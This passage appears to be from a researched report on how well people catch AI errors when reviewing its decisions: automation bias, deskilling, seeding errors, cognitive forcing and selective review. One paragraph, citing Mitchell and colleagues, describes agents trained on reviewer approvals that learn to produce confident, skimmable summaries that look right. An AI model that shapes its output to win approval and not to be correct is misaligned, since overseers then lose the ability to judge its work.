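| Payment | Accepted the AI's label outright | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any image independently | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
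| 3p, plus 6p for solving images on which the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus made people choose their own labels much more often but slightly reduced their accuracy. Many clicked the button to solve the image themselves and then entered the AI's answer. The rate of these matching answers was 45% with the flat bonus and 17% without it. Some of these people had presumably looked at the image and agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money.

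The targeted bonus improved accuracy where human judgement was most useful, but it also made the work more mentally demanding, and people got through fewer images. The bigger problem for an employer is that the scheme used the AI's own confidence to decide where to pay. If the insurer's AI applies last year's policy with high confidence, the reviewer gets no bonus for catching the mistake. About a third of the images were ones that people usually judged better than the AI did, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that occur once in 500 claims.

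### Training people to question the AI

Training might help reviewers catch errors that take knowledge to spot. A course could teach them what the AI tends to get wrong and remind them that fluent answers can be false.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, suggests that a general course on language models leaves doctors vulnerable to errors in AI advice. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the cases.

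Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT without being told to.

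Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so it cannot show whether training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. All of them also received advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much sound advice helped, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Errors were far more common than in most reviewers' work. The trial does show that a certificate in AI literacy is poor evidence that a doctor will catch the AI's mistakes.

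Training might instead aim to make people more sceptical. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who disliked AI and automation were more accurate than people who liked them, because they accepted fewer wrong figures. But they also rejected more correct ones. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so being quick to object improved accuracy. If only one figure in 500 had been wrong, the same attitude would have produced mostly false alarms. The study measured attitudes people already had, which a course may not be able to create.

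### Losing the skill to review

Even a well-trained reviewer may lose skill without practice, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The best-known evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work.

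Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

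The study did not assign centres or periods at random, so something other than the AI may explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. He also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

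The patients also differed between the two periods, but not all the differences would explain the result. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The endoscopists found cancer in six procedures in the earlier period and eight in the later one, too few cases to support much of a conclusion.

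A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then dropped to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better or worse than before.

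The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures and may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the AI is removed. This is only partly reassuring for people who review AI decisions every day, because their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%.

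In his review, Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost clinical skill. Budzyń and two co-authors, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian trial, have since described their study as hypothesis-generating. So the claim that AI erodes doctors' skills is plausible but far from established.

A better AI could make the problem worse if people learn mainly from its failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula for the smallest share of cases that a person must work through without leaning on the AI to keep their skill:

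*γ*/(*φp* + *γ*).

Here *γ* is how fast skill fades when the person relies on the AI, *φ* is how much they learn from dealing with one of its failures, and *p* is how often it fails. Suppose *φ* is ten times *γ*. At a 10% error rate, the person must work through half the cases themselves. At 1%, the share rises to 91%, which would defeat the purpose of having the AI.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct answers. *The Institutional Window* also considers a version in which checking a correct answer teaches half as much as dealing with a failure. The required share is then about 15% at the higher error rate and 17% at the lower one, so it still rises as the AI improves, but hardly enough to matter. A radiologist who studies a healthy scan properly probably learns something, so this version seems more realistic for reviewers who actually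 read their cases.

### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think that people who rely on AI agents get less practice at weighing evidence, lose track of what the system is doing and become less able to judge it, and that new users may never acquire the skill. They also describe a feedback loop that starts when a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. Developers treat the approval as a sign of success, and further training makes the agent produce more such summaries, which make the next reviewer's job even harder.

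The loop is plausible, given the evidence that training on human feedback can favour answers that merely look right, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it. Much of their evidence for declining skills concerns people who use AI to write or code, and some is self-reported. This evidence doesn't separate the effects of checking an AI from those of letting it do the work. Reviewers who approve everything may lose skills they might have kept by forming a careful view of every case.

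Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people using an agent are asked to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply is reasonable, but it addresses how hard the job is more than whether it damages a person's abilities.

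Their practical advice holds even if the strongest version of the argument doesn't. They advise employers to drop output targets that punish careful reading, avoid appointing reviewers who benefit when the AI's work is approved, rotate people between tasks, and treat missed seeded errors as a sign that someone needs a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. A bonus for catching seeded errors would use the data in this way.

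They also want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend the same for endoscopists in their 2025 letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Neither paper tests whether such practice preserves skill, and it can harm patients when the AI is useful. In a meta-analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites, endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If those figures hold in ordinary practice, switching off the AI for 100 patients would mean finding adenomas in about eight fewer of them. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this.

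## How can reviewers be tested, and what helps them catch more?

An employer can test reviewers with the simulated cases it gives them for practice, because it knows the right answers. Many organisations instead look at the override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers change. A low override rate can mean that the AI is good or that reviewers aren't paying attention.

### Why the override rate misleads

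Suppose two insurers each process 10,000 claims a day, and reviewers at each correctly override the AI on 18 of them. At the first, the AI makes 20 errors a day, so the reviewers catch 90%. At the second, it makes 200, so they catch 9%. Both logs show the same number of overrides, but two errors a day get through at the first insurer and 182 at the second.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The ICO's *Human review* also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. The logged reasons help a manager separate real catches from false alarms, but only a test can reveal anything about the errors that nobody noticed.

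A log is more useful if reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two answers agree, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI. When they differ, the final answer shows whether the reviewer switched to the AI's answer, and a later check can show whether that was a mistake.

The employer also has to decide what counts as success. The standard could be that the reviewer and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the reviewer alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The clinicians using AI therefore met the second standard but not the first.

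The first standard matters to a company deciding whether a reviewer adds anything to an AI it already uses. The second matters to patients or customers whose cases a person used to judge alone and now judges with an AI. Neither standard should use accuracy alone. The insurer's reviewer who objects readily catches 16 errors a day and flags 499 correct claims. If every flag reversed the AI's decision, wrong decisions would rise from 20 to 503 a day. If a flag only triggers a competent second look, the reviewer saves the insurer $96,000 a day in errors, and the second looks cost about $10,000.

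### Three ways to estimate what reviewers miss

The most direct way to test reviewers is to seed errors. Suppose the insurer slips five known errors a day into the work for 20 days, and its reviewers catch 60 of the 100. Their estimated hit rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. With 25 seeded errors the margin would be about 19 points, so a short test gives only a rough estimate of any one reviewer's hit rate.

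A reviewer who catches all ten seeded errors in a short test has not shown a hit rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a standard correction, which adds half an error to the number caught and one to the number seeded. The estimated hit rate is then 10.5/11, or about 95%, and the correction keeps d′ from becoming infinite.

Spreading the seeded errors out matters because people search differently when errors are rare. Adding five a day raises the prevalence only from 0.2% to 0.25%. If the insurer put all 100 into one day, prevalence would reach 1.2%, and the reviewers would probably do better than they do in ordinary work. If a reviewer misses a seeded error, the insurer also has to withdraw it before it affects a customer.

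A second method is to audit a random sample of decisions after the reviewers have finished with them. If a careful audit of *n* decisions finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. The reasoning is that, if a share *p* of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing *n* correct ones in a row would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which drops to about 5% when *np* is 3. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 careful checks. At three minutes each, that is 150 hours of work.

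Even a good operation may not get a clean audit. If 0.04% of claims are still wrong after review, an audit of 3,000 has a 70% chance of finding at least one error. Finding exactly one raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the insurer would need about 4,700 checks to reach the same limit as a clean audit of 3,000. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 80%, a clean audit needs 3,750 checks instead of 3,000.

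The third method uses two reviewers who check the same decisions independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests a hit rate of 50%. If ten errors are half of the total, there are 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so they missed about four. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

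The estimate assumes that an error one reviewer missed is no harder for the other to find. If there are ten more errors that neither reviewer could recognise, their lists and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but the true number of unseen errors is 14. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and two reviewers with the same training, looking at the same screen, probably have many in common.

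### Seeding errors to keep people looking

Seeded errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. At many airports, software called Threat Image Projection adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag, and a screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. The performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check which settings work best.

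Becker and colleagues ran four experiments in which students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. In the last one, 81 students searched for a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary displays. One block had 150 ordinary displays, and another had 50 extra displays that always contained a target.

On the ordinary displays, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Most of the gain came from the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra displays. Its hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's hit rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, the hit rate did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays.

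Eye tracking in another of the experiments suggests why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had often seen in the extra displays, but they did not inspect more shapes overall. If claims reviewers behave the same way, planting test payments that have an extra zero will do little to help them notice an out-of-date policy.

Students took only about 5% longer to decide that an ordinary display had no target, but they also had a third more displays to search, so the total extra work was large. The insurer would need a much smaller proportion of added cases. Adding about 184 seeded errors to its 10,000 claims would raise the prevalence of errors tenfold, to 2%, for less than 2% more work. No experiment has shown how much a tenfold rise from such a low starting point would help.

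Employers can also seed test cases in bursts. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers interrupted the search with ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained targets, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed no more of the rare targets than they did when targets were common. They also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without them, stayed about the same. In later studies of airport screeners and of laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer, bursts improved sensitivity as well. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

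Several simpler ideas failed in experiments listed by Becker and colleagues. People still missed rare targets when researchers made them wait before answering, split the display in two, or showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. People stopped missing rare targets when they were told to pick the item that most resembled a target, but this meant they picked something in every display, even when it contained no target. When researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the low-prevalence effect came back.

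### Using a second reviewer

A second reviewer ought to catch many of the first one's misses. If each catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 84%. But if each also flags 5% of correct decisions, together they will flag almost 10%. The usual answer is to bring in a third reviewer when the first two disagree, as the breast screening service in the Australian state of Victoria does.

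Two reviewers often miss the same things, though. Becker and colleagues report that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect in one set of experiments but not in another, where one person tended to miss the targets that the other missed.

Chen and Howe tested whether seeded cases would be a better use of the second reader's time. Participants, mostly students, searched noisy images for a soft-edged disc that stood in for a tumour. Under double reading, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

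The seeded cases probably led people to find more of the discs, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity was much the same under both arrangements. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth trying in a clinic. Only 14 people did the initial search. The seeded arrangement also gave each flagged image two chances of confirmation instead of one, which may explain some of the false alarms.

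This looks inconsistent with the results from Becker and colleagues, where false alarms hardly changed. The results probably differ because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it, whereas the soft-edged disc looked much like the background. Expecting more targets makes people search in the right places, but it also makes them readier to say "yes". That readiness does little harm if the targets are unmistakable, but an AI's subtle errors are more like the discs.

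Two reviewers may catch more errors if each looks for a different kind. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for a different kind. One claims reviewer could check policy dates while another checks the medical codes. Each would then need less time per claim, and the errors each tends to overlook would matter less, provided someone has identified all the important kinds of error.

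### Changing feedback and rewards

People miss fewer targets when they are told that they miss more than most. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), 60 people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, one group was told, falsely, that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group with no feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms did not reliably change. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect.

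Kunar and colleagues then gave people made-up feedback about misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both, but misses did not fall and false alarms rose. In further experiments, signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers.

If an employer invented such figures, its reviewers would probably stop trusting it once they found out. It can instead give them real figures by telling them what share of seeded errors they missed. That would also correct the lopsided feedback many reviewers get.

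Rewards have a similar but weaker effect. Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran online experiments, each with 36 people, in which participants looked for three targets of differing rarity and earned points towards a £25 lottery. When the rarest target earned the most points, people found it faster and missed it less often than when all targets earned the same, but they still missed it more often than the common ones. Other studies of rewards have had mixed results. The points in these experiments were worth very little, so the findings do not rule out a stronger effect from the larger bonuses that Yin and colleagues proposed for seeded errors.

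### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Many proposals would make reviewers reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer cannot become their starting point. This is a form of cognitive forcing, the term researchers use for ways of interrupting quick acceptance. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

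Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

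Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably. Overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticizes forcing for reducing reliance on good advice as well as bad.

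How much this drawback matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong a quarter of the time, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If the same percentages applied to the insurer's claims, which is far from certain, forcing reviewers to decide first would catch about four more errors a day, worth $23,000, and add about 500 false alarms, costing $10,000. With reviewers costing $50 an hour, this would be worth doing only if it added less than about a minute and a half to each claim.

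Later results are mixed. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions with 373 participants. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in that study, and they worked least well for people who do not enjoy demanding thinking.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. Those who consulted a customised GPT-4 from the start scored 85% on difficult cases, and those who worked out their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the other group. Everett and colleagues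 did not plant errors in the advice, and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. The trial is therefore better evidence on how to benefit from good advice than on how to resist bad advice.

In the same trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its supposedly independent analysis. Agreement between the physician and the AI is then weaker evidence that the answer is right. An employer that wants two independent judgements has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the reviewer.

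A stricter version keeps the person and the AI apart throughout. Each judges the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this method by recombining answers that people had given without AI. The answers came from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

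This doesn't make a clear case for independent judgement, because the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer matters most. It was more accurate overall because it did about ten points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time.

The reason is how people settle disagreements. People who disagreed with the AI's advice adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The second person, who had not seen the advice, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. These figures give a d′, which measures how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, of about 0.4 for the people with advice and 0.5 for the second person. So the second person was hardly better at telling them apart, but agreed with the AI much more often. Agreeing more often is useful for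 getting more right answers overall, but not for catching the AI's errors.

### Warning reviewers about particular answers

A system can warn the reviewer about doubtful decisions instead of slowing down every one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

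Half the physicians also saw two cues, called nudges in the study. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to show them roughly how far to trust it. The other gave a traffic light and an accuracy score for the particular recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

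This result is among the more encouraging because the traffic light gives physicians new information, which could help them tell good recommendations from bad ones, not just make them more suspicious. But the score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so it does not show how many errors the physicians caught or whether they rejected more good advice. The trial also tested both cues together, and half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than in most deployed systems.

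The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. Researchers had planted these errors, and a model may fairly easily detect a mistake it did not make. But similar models may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the physician would then see a reassuring green light on a wrong answer.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation helps most when it makes the answer quicker to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a highlighted route through a maze lets someone trace the path and see whether it hits a wall, but a written diagnosis provides no similarly quick way to check it.

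*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this pattern. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when they saw a partial explanation, meant to make them think for themselves, than when they saw none. They accepted even fewer with a full explanation. The answers in both tasks are fairly easy to check.

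Explanations can also make people worse at catching errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made tutoring decisions with help from an AI. Adding the AI's written reasoning made them more likely to accept its wrong answers, while highlighting parts of the text made no notable difference. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of AI advice with explanations and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The dermatologists in one of their datasets did no better when the advice came with explanations.

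The evidence on confidence scores is also mixed. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who were told when the AI was unsure did no better than people who saw explanations alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of both confidence scores and training as inconsistent. A score can direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases, but it will not help them catch errors that the AI makes confidently.

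Longer explanations can also increase false alarms, at least when the checker is an AI. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They caught almost every error however the recommendation was presented. But one model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the recommender's account of how it had checked its work grew more detailed. People may react differently, but an employer that measures only the share of errors caught would not notice if their false alarms rose too.

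### Breaks and rotation

Breaks address the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch, so they should help people who watch an agent's actions scroll past more than people who read cases one by one. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decrement seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read mammograms in a clinic, perhaps because they care about the result.

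Moving people between tasks could relieve boredom as well as fatigue, but reviewers who rotate too often may never learn what an ordinary case looks like. Little direct evidence shows whether breaks or rotation help people who review AI decisions. An employer can test them by comparing the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch just before and just after a break. If each reviewer sees only one seeded error a day, detecting a dip in one person would take months, so the comparison is more practical for a whole team.

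### More willing to object, or better at recognising errors?

Remedies that make reviewers expect errors or care more about them mostly lower the criterion. Invented feedback about misses clearly lowered it, and higher rewards for rare targets probably do too. Seeding errors lowers it when errors are hard to tell from correct work. When errors are easy to recognise, seeding can also improve sensitivity by directing reviewers' attention to the right places, but only for the kinds of error the employer seeds.

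Sensitivity is more likely to improve when the reviewer gets better evidence, such as an explanation that is quick to verify or input from a second reviewer who knows something the first does not. The traffic light for physicians may work this way, though the trial cannot separate the two effects. Judging first may have a little of both effects. Based on figures from Buçinca and colleagues, d′ was about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without it, both very low.

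The difference matters most for subtle errors. The insurer's reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 catches 44% of errors and flags 499 correct claims a day. Feedback or bonuses could persuade this reviewer to object often enough to catch 80%, but the reviewer would then flag about 2,550 correct claims a day. If better evidence raised d′ to 2.5 instead, the reviewer could catch 80% and still flag only 499.

A reviewer who cannot recognise an error at all would have to flag 80% of the correct claims, almost 8,000 a day, to catch 80% of the wrong ones. If the AI has applied last year's policy and the screen doesn't show the policy's dates, showing them will help more than any bonus.

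## Which decisions should a person check, and which should a machine check?

A company can send its reviewers only the cases where they are likely to help, and leave the rest to the AI or to a second automated system that checks it. To choose well, the company needs to know when human review improves on the AI alone.

### When a person improves on the AI

Suppose an AI gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer with the final say corrects a share *h* of the wrong decisions and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The results become more accurate only if *ph* is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*, which means that

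*h*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

When the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than three times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. At the insurer's error rate of 0.2%, the reviewer must be more than 499 times as likely.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

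Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
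| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will struggle most to judge when to trust an AI that outperforms them.

These were mostly older systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. But the shortfall has reappeared with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covered 420 newer papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, from 171 comparisons). AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. Still, the two analyses show the same pattern in almost entirely different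 studies.

In the newer analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned whether they had been right, which many reviewers of AI decisions never find out. Explanations were associated with better results when participants had this feedback and worse results when they didn't.

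A person can also help by having information the AI doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, case information the AI lacked, or both. On average, the case information improved the radiologists' performance, but the predictions did not.

A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having if a miss costs far more than a false alarm.

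### Sending people the doubtful cases

In selective review, a person sees only some of the decisions, usually the ones the AI is least sure about. It works as follows:

1. The AI gives each decision a confidence score. The scores should be calibrated, which means that about 99% of the decisions with a score of 99% turn out to be right.
2. The company sets a cut-off that gives reviewers no more cases than they can read properly.
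3. Decisions above the cut-off take effect at once, and those below it wait for a reviewer.
4. Reviewers also check a random sample of the confident decisions, to see whether the cut-off still works.

Suppose the insurer sends its five reviewers the 500 claims with the lowest confidence scores out of the day's 10,000, and these contain 14 of the 20 errors. The table compares this with a quick look at all 10,000 claims, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases.

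| | All 10,000 claims | Least confident 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 14.4 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| Prevalence of errors | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Errors no reviewer sees | 0 | 6 |
| Correct claims flagged | 499 | 24 |

If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the claims they review, they catch about 11 of the 20. The other nine get through, including six that the AI made confidently and no reviewer saw. If the reviewers instead looked quickly at all 10,000 claims, they would have to catch 56% of the errors to do as well, which seems optimistic at 14.4 seconds a claim. If each false alarm costs $20 and each missed error $6,000, as before, they would have to catch about 64%.

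The higher prevalence also makes it easier for a reviewer to improve on the AI. Reviewers with the final say now need to be about 35 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one, down from 499 times. But at 2.8%, errors are still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect. The claims that confuse the AI may also be harder for people, which would lower the hit rate.

The insurer can decide which claims to send by comparing the cost of a check with what it is likely to save:

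chance of an error × hit rate × cost of the error.

Each check costs about $5, made up of $4 for 4.8 minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour and about $1 for false alarms. Checking one of the doubtful claims saves an average of $134. Checking one of the 9,500 confident claims saves only about $3, because just six of them are wrong, so routine checks of those claims aren't worth the cost.

The insurer should send its largest claims to a person, however confident the AI is. If a wrong decision would cost $200,000, checking it saves about $100 on average, even at the error rate for claims the AI is confident about.

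### Testing selective review on fact-checking

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this approach in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, had no web access and gave the probability that each statement was true.

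In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on the screen. The researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judged correctly when the AI gave a probability of *x*. If the probabilities are calibrated, following the AI gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone when this number is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide when it is lower.

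When the AI's probability was 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, while people were right 62% of the time. But people did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the best policy gave them only the statements in between, a little under half of the total.

A second stage tested the policies on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's help | 68.9% |
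| People, with the AI's help | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its help | 74.9% |

People who decided every statement with the AI's help were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Giving people only the statements the AI was uncertain about was more accurate than either. Showing people the AI's probability for those statements made almost no difference, because a probability near 50% contains little information.

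People lowered accuracy in cases where the AI was confident, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. The radiologists in the other experiment, however, gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so professionals may need a different remedy.

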